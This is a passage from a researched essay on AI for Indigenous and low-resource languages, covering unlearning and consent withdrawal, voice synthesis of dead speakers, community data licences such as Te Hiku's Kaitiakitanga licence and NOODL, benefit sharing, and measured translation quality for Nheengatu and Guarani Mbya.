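Machine unlearning aims for the same result with less computation, by changing existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the material. A typical method trains the model to do badly on the passages it should forget while still doing well on others. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) applies unlearning to code models, which can memorise details such as a programmer's email address. *ParaPO* (2025) takes a related approach, training a language model to prefer a paraphrase to an exact copy. That may satisfy a publisher worried about copyright, but not a clan that wants its story removed, because the model can still produce the story in other words.

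Current methods can make a model much less likely to output a chosen passage, but they cannot show that the passage is gone, because memorised information is spread across many weights, as *ParaPO* notes, and nobody can simply cut it out. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that language models treated with several unlearning methods still contained about 21% of the information the methods were meant to remove. Rounding the weights to make the models smaller, a routine step before running them on a laptop, raised the figure to 83%.

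Unlearning also usually requires the recording itself, so a speaker who insists on deletion first may make unlearning impossible. Even if a recogniser perfectly unlearned one person's speech, it would still have learned the language from her neighbours. If she objected to the recogniser itself, the developer would have to stop offering it to meet her objection.

None of these steps works on weights that other people have downloaded. *WaxalNet* released more than 100 fine-tuned models. If a speaker withdrew, its team could retrain and replace the affected models on its own page, but it could not change the copies on other people's computers or the models built from those copies. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can replace them for every user at once. Pine and the Council ask companies to seek consent again before they deploy or distribute a model. This timing is sensible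 because it is the last point at which a refusal can be fully effective.

### A promise of full revocability

The African Languages Lab, a research group founded in 2020, collects translations and recordings through a free mobile app called All Voices. The paper *The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, 2025) describes participation as voluntary, "with full revocability rights". Contributors agree to dataset creation, model training and open-source distribution, and may withdraw their consent at any time.

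These promises conflict as soon as the lab publishes anything. Suppose a Twi speaker translates a sentence in the app, records it, and withdraws a year later. The lab can delete her translation and recording and leave them out of its next dataset. It could probably also retrain its translation model, a small version of Meta's Llama that the lab fine-tuned in a single pass over the data. But it cannot recall copies that it has distributed openly. The app also uses translations that other users have approved as source sentences for new translations, so by the time she withdraws, other contributors may have translated hers into Ewe and Hausa. Those translations are their work as well as hers.

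The lab could argue in defense of its promise that a right to withdraw from research usually means that researchers stop using the data, and that few people expect them to recall what they have published. Most contributors translating everyday sentences may never want to withdraw. But "full" suggests more than an end to the researchers' own use, and the ethics statement does not explain what happens to copies. The promise would be easier to defend if the lab told contributors that they could withdraw completely until a release date, and only from later releases after that.

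The lab already comes closer to keeping the promise for some of its data. Its agreements with contributing communities keep certain material from full public release, and it gives qualified researchers access after considering their purpose and institution. It therefore knows who has these files and can ask them to delete a recording, but it depends on them to do so.

### Synthetic voices

Withdrawing a recording from training protects a speaker's voice much less than it protects her words. Cai and colleagues explain that a modern synthesiser can imitate almost anyone from one short clip, without training on that person. Meta trained a separate synthesiser for each language, but a stranger could now copy a storyteller's voice from an open file in an archive. Closing public access to recordings is therefore still one of the most useful things an archive can do to protect voices.

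Researchers are also trying to stop synthesisers from imitating particular voices. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026) changes a model so that it cannot speak as anyone on a chosen list but can still imitate other people, and tests this on lists of one and 15 speakers. It concentrates on people whose speech was in the training data, on the theory that their voices are harder to suppress. A family that wanted this protection would probably have to give the company recordings of the voice it wanted blocked. The family would also have to approach every company that offers a synthesiser, and the block would not affect copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

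Pine and the Council report that Indigenous communities worry about AI that impersonates their members without consent, especially members who have died. Relatives in mourning can put a recording away, but they can't do the same with a voice synthesiser that strangers have.

The safest rule is to imitate a dead speaker's voice only if she agreed to it while alive, since she can no longer object. The rule causes the most difficulty where the last fluent speakers died without anyone asking them. The community may want to recover its elders' pronunciation, but a synthesiser based on a living learner's voice might teach children the learner's accent. Relatives of a dead speaker might also disagree, with one granddaughter wanting the voice for a children's dictionary and another finding the idea unbearable.

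A community that decides to go ahead can keep more control by publishing sound files instead of the synthesiser. It could generate a few hundred dictionary words and phrases, let the relatives listen to each one, and then delete the weights or keep them on its own computer. Anyone could still clone the voice from the published clips, as they could from an ordinary recording. But the community would decide which words and phrases its own dictionary includes in her voice, and it could take the clips down if the relatives changed their minds.

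## Community licences and data agreements

A community that keeps a model or a recording on its own computer can refuse to share it until the other side accepts conditions, even if somebody else owns the copyright or, as with a list of everyday words, nobody does. A user who accepts the conditions by signing a document or opening an account enters into a contract. The contract can forbid things that copyright law would allow, but it binds only the people who accept it. A public licence, such as a Creative Commons licence, relies on copyright and gives advance permission to anyone who meets its conditions, without a signature.

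### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that Peter-Lucas Jones runs, began as a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, in December 1990. Five tribes own it collectively. On one programme, elders who were native speakers gave interviews on many subjects so that listeners could hear the Māori of their own region. Staff also took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to community meetings.

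*He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, 2022), the station's own history, describes a meeting in May 2013 at which elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that started its move to digital. They gave it the mission of spreading the Māori spoken in the region. The station therefore had a collective mandate from the tribes that own it, but not individual consent from the people on older tapes. In 2014 it put its recordings on its own website, partly because 84% of the tribes' members live outside the Far North. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of archived audio, and its staff had learned how long Māori takes to transcribe.

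A 2018 grant paid for Te Hiku's project to teach computers Māori. To get transcribed speech quickly, Te Hiku ran a competition in which people read Māori sentences aloud on a website. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku credits the competition's success to the trust it had built as a tribal radio station. WAXAL's partners collected about 120 transcribed hours per language in three years, though of more natural speech. Te Hiku combined the new recordings with archive material to build a speech recogniser that reached 92% accuracy in 2021, according to IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence*.

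Companies soon wanted the collection, but Te Hiku turned down Lionbridge, an American firm that gathered language data for technology companies. It also declined to release the recordings under an open licence, which would have let any such firm use them for free. Jones warns that Indigenous people without control of their data "will be landless in the digital world, too". But according to the station's history, Indigenous people who lock knowledge away to prevent exploitation may also keep it from their own relatives, so that nobody passes it on.

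Te Hiku chose to share its tools and keep its data. Its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence sets the terms and has a version for each tool. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers its speech service, which turns audio into text, and offers access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. According to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024), users must first sign a binding agreement not to use the service for surveillance, tracking, building Māori collections, mining Māori data or anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty.

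Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its transcription website, explicitly bans building Māori datasets and language models. Under the licence, a Māori radio station could transcribe its own interviews with the service, but a company could not run thousands of hours of Māori video through it and train a rival model on the transcripts. The ban matters because a good recogniser's transcripts can be used as training data, so anyone with unlimited use of the service could soon do without Te Hiku.

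People who send audio to Te Hiku Media's speech service remain the guardians of that audio and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. Learners who use Te Hiku's pronunciation app, Rongo, give up more control, because the app's *Kaitiakitanga License* makes Te Hiku the guardian of what they share and allows it to use that material to improve its own speech models.

### Comparing the terms

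Te Hiku keeps its data, whereas the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) makes data available and requires some users to give something in return. Two African legal scholars, Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, led the team that wrote it. *NOODL*, a project page from CIPIT, the Nairobi centre that audited Masakhane's data, reports that the licence was first used in 2025, for recordings of Dholuo at Maseno University in Kenya. Dholuo has about five million speakers. The people who made the dataset took part in workshops on how to share it and chose the licence themselves.

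NOODL starts from the terms of CC BY-SA. Tarkowski (2026), in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, explains that only these terms apply to users in Africa and in countries elsewhere that the World Bank does not class as high-income. Before using the data, all other users must also provide a benefit that the dataset's provider chooses. The benefit could be money, access to computers, training, or a part in developing the system.

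The Miami Tribe of Oklahoma and the Canadian project kiyânaw use contracts. The tribe runs the Indigenous Languages Digital Archive (ILDA), software in which tribes organise old documents about their languages for teaching. Its *ILDA User Agreement* (2025) covers the people who use the archive and the tribes that contribute material. Cloudcraft Software, a company in Edmonton, operates kiyânaw, a group of apps for learning and transcribing Indigenous languages, and sets out the rules in kiyânaw's *Terms of Service* (2026).

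| Terms | Who may use the material or tool | Commercial use | Training a model | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media's speech service | People who sign an agreement | Not on the list of banned uses | No building of Māori collections | No clause |
| NOODL | Anyone | Allowed | Allowed | A benefit, due before use, from users in high-income countries |
| ILDA | Users the tribe authorises; the public can see what contributors leave open | Banned | No clause on AI, but bans on robots and unauthorised copying | No clause |
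| kiyânaw | Account holders aged 14 or over | Banned without a written agreement | Banned without written consent from the community and every contributor | Free for individuals; organisations pay per user |

A fifth document, the Esethu licence, comes from Lelapa AI, a South African research lab, which first used it for recordings of isiXhosa. It follows NOODL's design but separates Africa from everywhere else. When Okorie and Omino's team consulted on NOODL, people from the lab had argued that developing countries are not equal to one another either. A company in Brazil can use the Dholuo recordings on the easier terms, but it would not get those terms under Esethu.

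Location is a rough proxy for power. In April 2026, NOODL did not require users in China to offer a benefit, although some of the largest AI companies are Chinese. Te Hiku Media, a charity in a high-income country, would have to offer one, and so would a Dholuo teacher in London. An advantage of leaving the benefit open is that the provider could ask the teacher for something small. But someone has to respond to the teacher's request, and the licence does not oblige that person to consult the speakers. Tarkowski would like more worked examples of benefits and a stronger role for the language community in choosing them.

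The Miami Tribe's agreement never mentions AI. It allows fair use, as AILLA's does, but avoids the same gap by also banning access by robots or any other automatic means, for any purpose, and copying by hand without written consent. A developer might persuade a court that training a model on the archive was fair use, but would still have broken the agreement by collecting the data. Tribes that contribute material keep ownership of it and choose who can see it. If they don't choose, the public can see it.

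kiyânaw's ban is the broadest. It covers training, fine-tuning and testing a model, and also letting a model look things up in the database while it answers a question. It applies to academics and hobbyists as well as companies. The terms explain that until communities decide whether and how AI should deal with their languages, "our default is no". A community that decides in favour will still need written consent from every individual involved, and one contributor can block it. If a contributor has died, nobody can supply that signature, and the terms do not mention heirs. For a recording of an elder, the default could become permanent even if the whole family wanted a speech recogniser.

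### Ending an agreement and settling disputes

A user who breaks the Miami Tribe's terms immediately loses access and must return or destroy any copies if the tribe requires it. A contributing tribe can ask for its material back when its agreement ends, but any restriction it places on a file applies only from then on. kiyânaw's operator may store and display a recording until the contributor deletes it, and may keep backups for a short period afterwards. The operator also promises to work with a community's representatives to remove material, however many members contributed it.

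Te Hiku's licence for the speech service has no termination clause. It hardly needs one, because Te Hiku runs the service and can stop answering a user's requests. NOODL requires a company to provide the benefit before it uses the data, so a company that uses the data without doing so arguably never had permission.

The Miami Tribe's law governs its agreement, along with any federal laws the tribe considers relevant. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute, the tribe decides it, with no appeal, and it keeps its immunity from being sued. This reverses the usual position of Indigenous peoples, who have had to argue about their heritage in other people's courts, but an outside judge might hesitate to uphold a clause that lets one side decide its own case. Other federally recognised tribes that use the archive do not have to accept this procedure. kiyânaw uses Alberta law, which makes it easier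 to take a dispute to an ordinary court but gives no special weight to Cree or Dene ideas about who owns a story. Its operator promises to interpret any ambiguity in favour of contributors and communities. Te Hiku's licence does not name a governing law, though the agreement that users sign may do so.

### When a company asks for the data

*Not always about you* (Liu, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) presents a thought experiment in which a company offers to help communities with language technology if they make their data public or hand over ownership. The Elephant community, whose language has ten million speakers and government support, accepts. The Ocelot community, with half a million speakers, wants time to think. The Coyote community has only a handful of fluent speakers, and the company offers to make learning apps in exchange for owning the data. Coyote refuses because an earlier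 researcher stopped returning recordings and the government had once tried to wipe out the language.

Coyote then does the work without the company. After five years it has about 16 hours of transcribed recordings, six of them entirely in its own language, and its speech recogniser gets nearly 40% of words wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that the recogniser may still be good enough to draft transcripts for people to correct.

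Liu and colleagues also surveyed 23 real language teachers from four North American communities, and all but one thought that teaching apps could be useful. Four saw no use for speech recognition, and one teacher described it as a way for linguists to get funding. By refusing the company's offer, Coyote therefore gives up the kind of tool that teachers want most, but has good reason to reject the terms. Liu and colleagues recommend that the most fluent elders should have at least a shared copyright in all the data, which their descendants would inherit, and that speech recognition should not require outside companies to own anything.

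Communities and companies rarely publish their negotiations, so it is hard to tell how often real companies make such demands. Public cases suggest that a community can offer something other than ownership. Te Hiku refused to give up its recordings and now provides transcription to others. Cloudcraft sells seats, so an employer can pay for its staff to learn a language, but promises never to sell the content as a dataset. It shows these customers a community's material only after consulting the community and having it confirm what they may see. The Lakota speakers who gave a publisher unrestricted permission received an hourly fee, and their tribe is now in court over the recordings.

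### Running an agreement

A licence needs people to keep it working after lawyers have written it. Speakers of Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, do this themselves on a platform called Vavanagi. Hula has about 10,000 speakers, many of whom belong to a WhatsApp community. Members of its language group wondered whether AI could speed up their Bible translation. One of them, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, built the platform with AI coding assistants. In *Vavanagi*, Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) put the platform's technical costs at under US$20.

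An administrator loads English sentences, volunteers translate them into Hula in writing and sometimes aloud, and four reviewers check the results. The reviewers are the administrators of the WhatsApp group, so Vavanagi did not have to create a new body and persuade people to respect it. So far 77 translators have produced 12,124 sentence pairs, and reviewers accepted 91% at the first attempt. Translators, most of whom are in the village, earn 0.10 kina a sentence from a fund to which Hula people in the cities contribute between 10 and 100 kina each. At that rate the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina, which twelve donations of 100 kina would roughly cover.

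Olewale and colleagues propose a five-level scale of community involvement and place their own project at the top, because Hula people started it, designed it, run it and govern the data. The first three claims seem fair. The claim about data is harder to judge, because the paper names no licence for the collection and gives no process for deciding on a company's request to use it. One administrator can export the approved sentences, and the database is on Firebase, a Google service. The community controls the account but does not physically hold the data, which is what OCAP means by possession. These gaps have done no harm yet and would be easy to fill before the team trains its planned translation model and speech recogniser.

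Mozilla Data Collective, run by the Mozilla Foundation, is a website where other groups can publish their datasets. Each provider keeps ownership of its dataset and chooses the terms, so a small university team does not have to build its own system for handling requests. The site hosts the Dholuo recordings under NOODL and Common Voice under CC0. Letting providers choose the terms helps only communities that are themselves the provider, or that have some influence over the university or company that is. Mozilla also supported the development of NOODL and commissioned Tarkowski's report, which nonetheless discusses the licence's weaknesses openly.

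The third approach is to train communities to set up their own arrangements. UNESCO, Microsoft and the GovLab, a research centre at New York University, are promoting "data commons", in which a community decides how others may use its data and receives a share of the benefits. They discussed the idea with Indigenous leaders in New York in September 2026, and UNESCO published the conclusions on 21 October. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) notes that the conclusions are not binding, and that it matters who convenes such a discussion when one host is a technology company. The Mapuche leaders who objected to Microsoft's Mapudungun software had made much the same point.

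The New Commons Incubator offers five or six teams six months of workshops and mentoring. Its organisers promise not to collect, store or use data about Indigenous communities, so Microsoft does not gain a dataset by taking part. Indigenous data experts judge the applications. Teams that are not Indigenous may apply if they can show a continuing relationship with a community and its support for the project. As proof, they can provide a letter from an Indigenous leader, an agreement with a governing body, or the approval of an expert whom the incubator's steering committee recognises. An expert's approval is much weaker evidence that the community agreed. Each team finishes with a proposal to show funders, but still has to find the money to run a data commons for years.

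In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) observes that arrangements like NOODL, Esethu and Te Hiku's licence take a lot of time and trust to put into practice, which slows dataset growth. Marivate, who works at Lelapa AI, is sympathetic to these arrangements. For a language with few speakers, the people who would answer data requests and negotiate benefits are often the same people who teach the language.

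### Who can enforce the terms

Suppose a student signs Te Hiku's agreement, transcribes 500 hours of another station's Māori broadcasts and posts the text online. A company then trains a model on the text. Te Hiku can end the student's access and sue for breach of contract, but the student probably has no money, and Te Hiku has no contract with the company. The other station may own the copyright in its broadcasts and could sue the company over the copying, but the company could rely on any copyright exceptions that apply where it made the copies.

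kiyânaw's users make their contract with Cloudcraft. If one of them trains a model on an elder's stories, Cloudcraft can sue for breach, but the elder's community generally cannot, because it is not a party. The elder can sue only over rights she holds herself, such as copyright. The Miami Tribe is better placed, since it is both the community and the other party to the contract. Yet its agreement leaves contributing tribes to enforce their own ownership rights, and a company that scraped a public page could argue that it never accepted any terms. In the EU, the exception for research mining also overrides contracts, so a university there with a kiyânaw account might be able to ignore the ban on training.

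A public licence works better when a file is passed on. Someone who gets the Dholuo recordings from a friend has no more right to copy them than the friend had, so NOODL's conditions still apply. This advantage disappears when the law requires no permission, and Creative Commons licences state that they do not regulate such uses. If the same holds for NOODL, which builds on them, a company could train on the Dholuo recordings in Japan, or in the United States if a court accepted fair use, without providing any benefit. Tarkowski also regards enforcement as an open question because somebody has to monitor who is using the data.

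Attaching the licence terms to the material helps a little, because later recipients can hardly claim not to have known about them. A New Zealand government lab uses the Kaitiakitanga licence for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, and includes the licence wording in each image, report or video, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. However, nobody can attach a notice to what a model has learned from such material.

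Te Hiku's strongest protection is therefore to keep the recordings and model weights itself. The company in the example got 500 hours of transcripts, but not the recordings that 2,500 people made or the weights trained on them, because Te Hiku never handed those over. Kukutai, a Māori scholar of data sovereignty, similarly concludes that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves, because New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective rights.

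### Whether a restricted licence is open

The usual test of openness is the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition, which requires that anyone may use a work for any purpose, under conditions no stricter than giving credit and sharing on the same terms. NOODL fails this test because a user in Ohio must give a benefit in return that is not required of a user in Nairobi. CC BY-NC also fails the test.

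Some advocates of openness told NOODL's drafters that they were restricting access to common property. Tarkowski replies that NOODL is neither closed nor proprietary, because anyone can use the data under a standard licence. Okorie and Omino argue that identical terms are unfair to people in unequal positions. A multinational can combine a free Dholuo dataset with its own data and computers, and release a product before anyone in Kenya has finished building one. Local developers can then be left without customers, even though they have the same legal right to use the data.

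That is a good argument for the licence, but it does not make the licence open in the established sense. This matters because funders of African datasets usually require CC0, so a team that prefers NOODL may have to give up either the licence or the grant. Okorie found in workshops that many language technologists used open licences without fully understanding them, and thinks funders should let the people who make the data choose the licence. The Open Knowledge Foundation, which maintains the definition of openness, has also begun to change its position. *Towards a Sustainable Data Commons Ecosystem* (2026), which it published, proposes that communities should decide democratically what data to share, with whom and for what purpose.

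Sámi language technologists have released tools under open licences for some twenty years, yet they find that existing software and data licences fall short of the CARE principles. Moshagen and colleagues also warn that language models could soon write most of the Indigenous-language text online, and that readers could then no longer trust it to be authentic. A licence that allows every purpose cannot prevent this, and even NOODL has no general ban on any kind of use. Te Hiku's licence at least lets Te Hiku refuse users whose purpose conflicts with Māori values.

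Special terms also make datasets harder to combine. CC BY-SA forbids adding conditions when sharing adapted material, and NOODL includes an extra condition. A researcher who merged the Dholuo recordings with a CC BY-SA collection and published the result would probably break one of the two licences, even if that researcher worked in Nairobi.

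## What speaker communities receive in return

A dataset provider who chooses a benefit under NOODL, the African data licence, must also decide who should receive it. Payment to a speaker, like the fees for the Lakota recordings, rewards one person for some hours of work and stops when the work does. A benefit to the community, such as a school dictionary or a share of licence income, also reaches people who never recorded anything. A benefit to humanity is for everyone, including people who will never hear the language. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2024) appeal to this last kind of benefit in *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* when they compare the death of a language with the destruction of an archaeological site.

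A project can provide any one of these without the others. A linguist might pay a storyteller well and publish a grammar that scholars use, but produce nothing that local teachers could use. Marivate observes that researchers often ask communities for intensive work on data without offering matching recognition, money or influence over the models. Pine and the First Peoples' Cultural Council suggest that communities ask a company how it will share whatever it gains, financial or otherwise.

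### Copies, books and relationships

Linguists learned that a community may get little from a safely archived collection. Holton, in *From Community to Archive and Back*, writes that people often assumed archives would help to revive languages, but paid much more attention to preserving data than to access and use. They saw documentation as a race to record the last speakers. A returned cassette is useless to a family with no cassette player, and a hard disk of files named by date is little help to someone looking for an aunt's stories. A conference talk, *The digital archive Is useless*, adds that archiving and teaching can fail when they do not fit a community's values and its ways of managing what it owns.

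Training can benefit a community for longer than copies of the collected material, because a trained speaker can go on transcribing and making lessons after the grant ends. Fitzgerald reviews four decades of such work in *Reflections on language community training* and concludes that documentation is better when training accompanies it. Krajinović describes a project in Erakor, a Nafsan-speaking community in Vanuatu, that combined technical training with speech recognition so that local people could build their own collection. In *Documentary Linguistics and Community Relations*, Rice (2011) argues that work of this kind, which some university linguists see as community service, can lead to both traditional linguistic research and new topics. Rice also asks who controls the research.

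Even training can disappoint people if the linguist does not stay involved afterwards. Dobrin (2005), in *When our values conflict with theirs*, describes about a year and a half of fieldwork in a mountain village in Papua New Guinea. The villagers' language, Arapesh, had no good speakers under forty. They ran an Arapesh preschool that people throughout the region admired, and Dobrin kept out of it because it seemed to be doing well without an outsider. Dobrin later decided that this had been a mistake, because the school was partly a performance to attract outsiders' interest, and that interest helped the villagers work together.

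In Melanesia, Dobrin explains, people build relationships by exchanging things, so a wealthy visitor who keeps a polite distance seems disdainful. Villagers would ask for an object and then promptly give it away, because they cared more about the relationship. They were also grateful that someone was recording their language, and Dobrin thinks linguists should still make books, but the books keep their value only if the linguist stays in touch and keeps helping. Dobrin suggests that languages die in Melanesia partly because people feel that nobody is listening.

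Dobrin's argument applies most clearly to Melanesia. Elsewhere, many communities want outsiders to hand over control and step back, and a tribe suing a publisher over recordings of its elders may not want a lasting relationship with that publisher. Dobrin and Schwartz (2016), in *Collaboration or Participant Observation?*, argue that the literature on collaborative methods neglects some of the most pressing difficulties in linguists' relationships with communities. Linguists have to find out what people in each place expect of them.

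A developer who releases a free app and moves on to the next language has given the community a product, like a book, rather than an ongoing relationship. The Arapesh villagers might have valued the app and still felt abandoned. Companies also find it harder than linguists do to stay in touch with communities, because staff change jobs and managers cancel projects.

### How well the models work

An app that works badly is of little use to a community, even when its developers mean well. Nheengatu, an Indigenous language of the Brazilian Amazon, is a useful example because two teams have measured how well machine translators handle it. Jesuit missionaries spread its ancestor up the river, and it was the region's common language for about two centuries, until the colonial government imposed Portuguese in 1757. Estimates of the number of speakers today range from 6,000 to 20,000. Nheengatu has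 been an official language of the municipality of São Gabriel da Cachoeira since 2002, and in 2023 fifteen Indigenous translators completed a Nheengatu version of Brazil's constitution. As of August 2026, Google Translate did not cover the language.

Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, fine-tuned a multilingual translation model on about 13,000 pairs of Portuguese and Nheengatu sentences. They scored its translations with chrF++, which measures how closely the sequences of letters and words in a machine translation match those in a human one, with 100 for a perfect match.

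| Type of text | Into Nheengatu | Into Portuguese | Portuguese left untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles of the constitution | 32.8 | 38.1 | 13.8 |
| Dictionary examples | 64.5 | 58.8 | 12.2 |
| Conversation | 47.5 | 49.4 | 9.3 |

The dictionary examples are short, and some resemble the training sentences, so the middle row overstates how well the system translates. An earlier version trained only on written text scored 23 when translating conversation into Nheengatu. Adding 3,408 training pairs, a third of them from transcribed speech, doubled that score and barely changed the scores on written text. A developer who tested only on written text would have missed the problem, even though most minority languages are mainly spoken.

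The scores are also a weak guide to usefulness. A system that repeated the correct translation three times in a row would still score 71. In at least three of the 20 constitutional passages the team inspected, the machine's translation was closer to the Portuguese than the human translation used to score it. No speakers have yet rated the system. In a 2025 contest for Indigenous languages of the Americas, similar systems scored between 13 and 36 when translating from Spanish into languages that included Quechua and Nahuatl. Those tests used different texts, so the higher Nheengatu scores do not show that the Nheengatu translator is better.

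Pinhanez and colleagues at IBM Research and the University of São Paulo had people judge how useful machine translations into English would be to a proficient speaker who was writing. For Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language with about 6,000 speakers in Brazil, only 7% of 300 translations were good enough to use without correction, and about 40% were very wrong. For their first Nheengatu translator, the usable share was 18%. It rose to 48% after they removed 6% of the sentence pairs and corrected basic errors in about 10%. The cleaning also changed the test sentences, which came from the same sources as the training data, so the translator would probably do worse on a letter or a news report. Still, a speaker with a few weeks to correct the data might improve a small model more than a developer with a larger computer.

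Pine and the Council warn that, to their knowledge, almost no AI technology can reach English-level quality in any Indigenous language, and that a company may demonstrate its product in English without saying so. The Brazilian translation results support the warning about quality, but it is probably too strong for speech recognition, given how accurate Te Hiku's Māori recogniser is. Tools well below English quality can still be useful, as the Ikema recogniser is for people transcribing recordings.

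Some older estimates of what is possible are for large language models, not translation models. In *The Ethical Question*, Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no usable large language model built on less text than the 2.7 billion words available in Icelandic. South Sámi, spoken by about 500 people in Norway and Sweden, has two million words of text. Wiechetek and colleagues estimated that every speaker would have to write non-stop for ten years to produce enough. This estimate assumes that a model must learn a language mainly from texts in that language. Carraro and colleagues started from a model that already translated about 200 languages, and Wiechetek and colleagues also note that translation models need far less text.

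Marivate reports that the best model on AfroBench, a set of tests in African languages, averaged 59% across 64 languages. That model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones, so the figure probably understates what current models can do. Newer models do not solve the main problem Marivate describes, a shortage of people who know these languages well enough to check what the models write.

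### Mistakes in a small language

In September 2022 Typhoon Merbok struck western Alaska, and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency sent out instructions in Alaska Native languages for applying for help. Speakers, including people who had lost property, could not understand them. Pine and the Council say that people believe AI translated the notices. The cause is uncertain, because linguists who examined them found words that seemed to come from an old collection of Siberian Yupik stories, and a careless contractor could have pasted those together by hand. Either way, the agency paid for text that nobody competent had checked.

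The AI-written vocabulary books on Amazon do slower damage, because a learner with no fluent relatives may memorise false words for months before anyone notices. In a case Pine and the Council cite, Amazon removed a questionable Plains Cree book after journalists from APTN, a Canadian Indigenous broadcaster, contacted the company, but a community can't rely on journalists to find every such book.

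Accurate training data can also cause errors. Pinhanez and colleagues tested how training on the New Testament affected their Guarani Mbya translator. A version trained only on the Bible turned "is your father at home?" into "but what do you want me to do for you". A version trained on dictionary examples, stories and school texts showed no biblical traces in a sample of 15 sentences. Training on both sources gave the best scores, even on sentences unrelated to religion.

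The team read all 300 translations from the combined version and found that the improvement came with possible biblical contamination in 14 of them (4.7%). In one, a hunter killed "three of the jesus" instead of three tapirs. Some of the 14 are doubtful, such as one that mentions washing feet. The rate is low, but a reader who does not know Guarani Mbya could not tell which sentences to distrust, and for many Indigenous people Bible translation is part of the history of colonisation. Pinhanez and colleagues advised against releasing the combined version widely and left the final decision to the communities. The thesis *On the Ethics and Linguistic Impacts of Using the Bible* examines the same trade-off for Yucatec Maya. Developers sometimes have an alternative to religious text. Only 23 of Carraro and colleagues' training pairs for Nheengatu are religious.

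Wiechetek and colleagues, who build language tools at the Arctic University of Norway, argue that flawed machine-written text could change a small language. Most writers of digital South Sámi texts learned the language at school, in a few hours a week. In one survey, about 9% of the words were misspelled, or two in a typical sentence, compared with one in every eight sentences in Icelandic. Learners also copy Norwegian grammar. The idiomatic way to say "I have red trousers" is literally "mine are red trousers", but many write "I own red trousers". A model learns whichever form is more frequent. People then publish its output, and later models train on that text. Children could end up learning forms from these models that differ from the official South Sámi standard.

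As an example of such text, they had a 2024 system translate a news sentence about protesters who blocked a road in Oslo to demand the removal of two wind farms. The South Sámi translation left out the blockade, used several words that do not exist, and made it seem that the wind farms violated human rights by themselves. One sentence cannot show how much bad text is in circulation, and newer systems may do better. The Nheengatu experiment is stronger evidence for part of the argument, because before its data was cleaned, the translation model had learned to reproduce faults in it, such as blank translations.

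Wiechetek and colleagues accept that a rough translation can help someone who cannot read the original, as long as nobody republishes it unchecked. Their own tools, including spelling checkers, rely largely on grammatical rules that linguists and speakers write by hand, so an expert can find and change the rule that caused a mistake. They object to companies that take a community's texts for free and sell back a tool that speakers cannot modify. In *Exploring Limitations and Risks of LLM-Based Grammatical Error Correction for Indigenous Languages* (2025), Pirinen and Wiechetek tested language models on correcting North Sámi grammar and reported both possibilities and limitations.

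### Writing tools in Brazilian schools

The IBM and University of São Paulo team first took its translator to a Guarani Mbya high school on the outskirts of São Paulo in 2023, after a series of meetings with the community. It held 14 workshops and began with a poor translator so that students would see the researchers fail. The students hardly used it, and the team saw little use of a later version's word suggestions. Having something to write about seemed to help more. One of the best sessions used pictures of a recent Guarani land-rights protest and the riot police's response. By the third workshop with the later version, students were writing longer sentences.

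The community had received fast internet only a year earlier and was still debating which websites to allow. After four months, it asked the team to stop while it considered how to proceed, because it was worried about exposing its language and culture online. Pinhanez and colleagues suspended the work and assured the community that they had collected no language data. They had also kept their models private, so the community could still change its mind. The community received no tool from the project, but it made a decision about AI that many communities never get to make.

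The team then turned to Nheengatu and the Baré people near São Gabriel da Cachoeira, many of whom speak it in place of a language they lost. Pinhanez, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) report in *Designing a writing assistant for the Nheengatu Language* that a local assembly approved the partnership in April 2024 and that two villages volunteered. In May 2025 the university signed an agreement with the villages and FOIRN, the federation of Indigenous organisations of the Rio Negro. The researchers proposed the assistant, whereas Vavanagi was the Hula speakers' own idea. But two teachers corrected the dictionary and picked out words unsuitable for school. Teachers also wanted the local spelling, which led to important changes in the tools, according to the project's website, Yẽgatu Digital. Students proposed names for the app, and 37 of 96 voters chose *Pinimasa Yẽgatu Rupi*, "Writing in Yẽgatu".

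In July 2025 the team interviewed 25 teachers and students. Most students could read and write Nheengatu but were embarrassed to speak it. They had no easy way to type letters with a tilde on their phones, and teachers wanted materials that a substitute could follow. A keyboard, recorded pronunciations and a lesson plan would meet many of these needs without a large model. Communities have long asked linguists for similar things.

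Each village also received a classroom with 20 tablets, satellite internet and solar power. Each classroom cost about US$8,500, and a private donor paid for the equipment. Teachers soon used it to show videos in other lessons and to take online courses. FOIRN has expressed interest in classrooms for ten more Baré schools. This is good evidence that the people concerned find the project useful, though they may value the internet connection more than the writing assistant. Pinhanez and colleagues say it is too early to judge the project's success. The remote facilitators do not speak Nheengatu, could not always hear the class, and found some students too shy to admit difficulties.

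The villages can run the classrooms but not yet the whole system. A trained resident looks after each room, with money from a university AI centre that IBM helps to fund. IBM has not published its translator. This protects the language from strangers but presumably means the teachers need IBM's help to change the translator. Carraro and colleagues released the weights of their translator, so a Nheengatu speaker with some technical help could run and adapt it without asking anyone. However, they report no community authorisation, and they were still waiting for permission to redistribute some of the texts they used.

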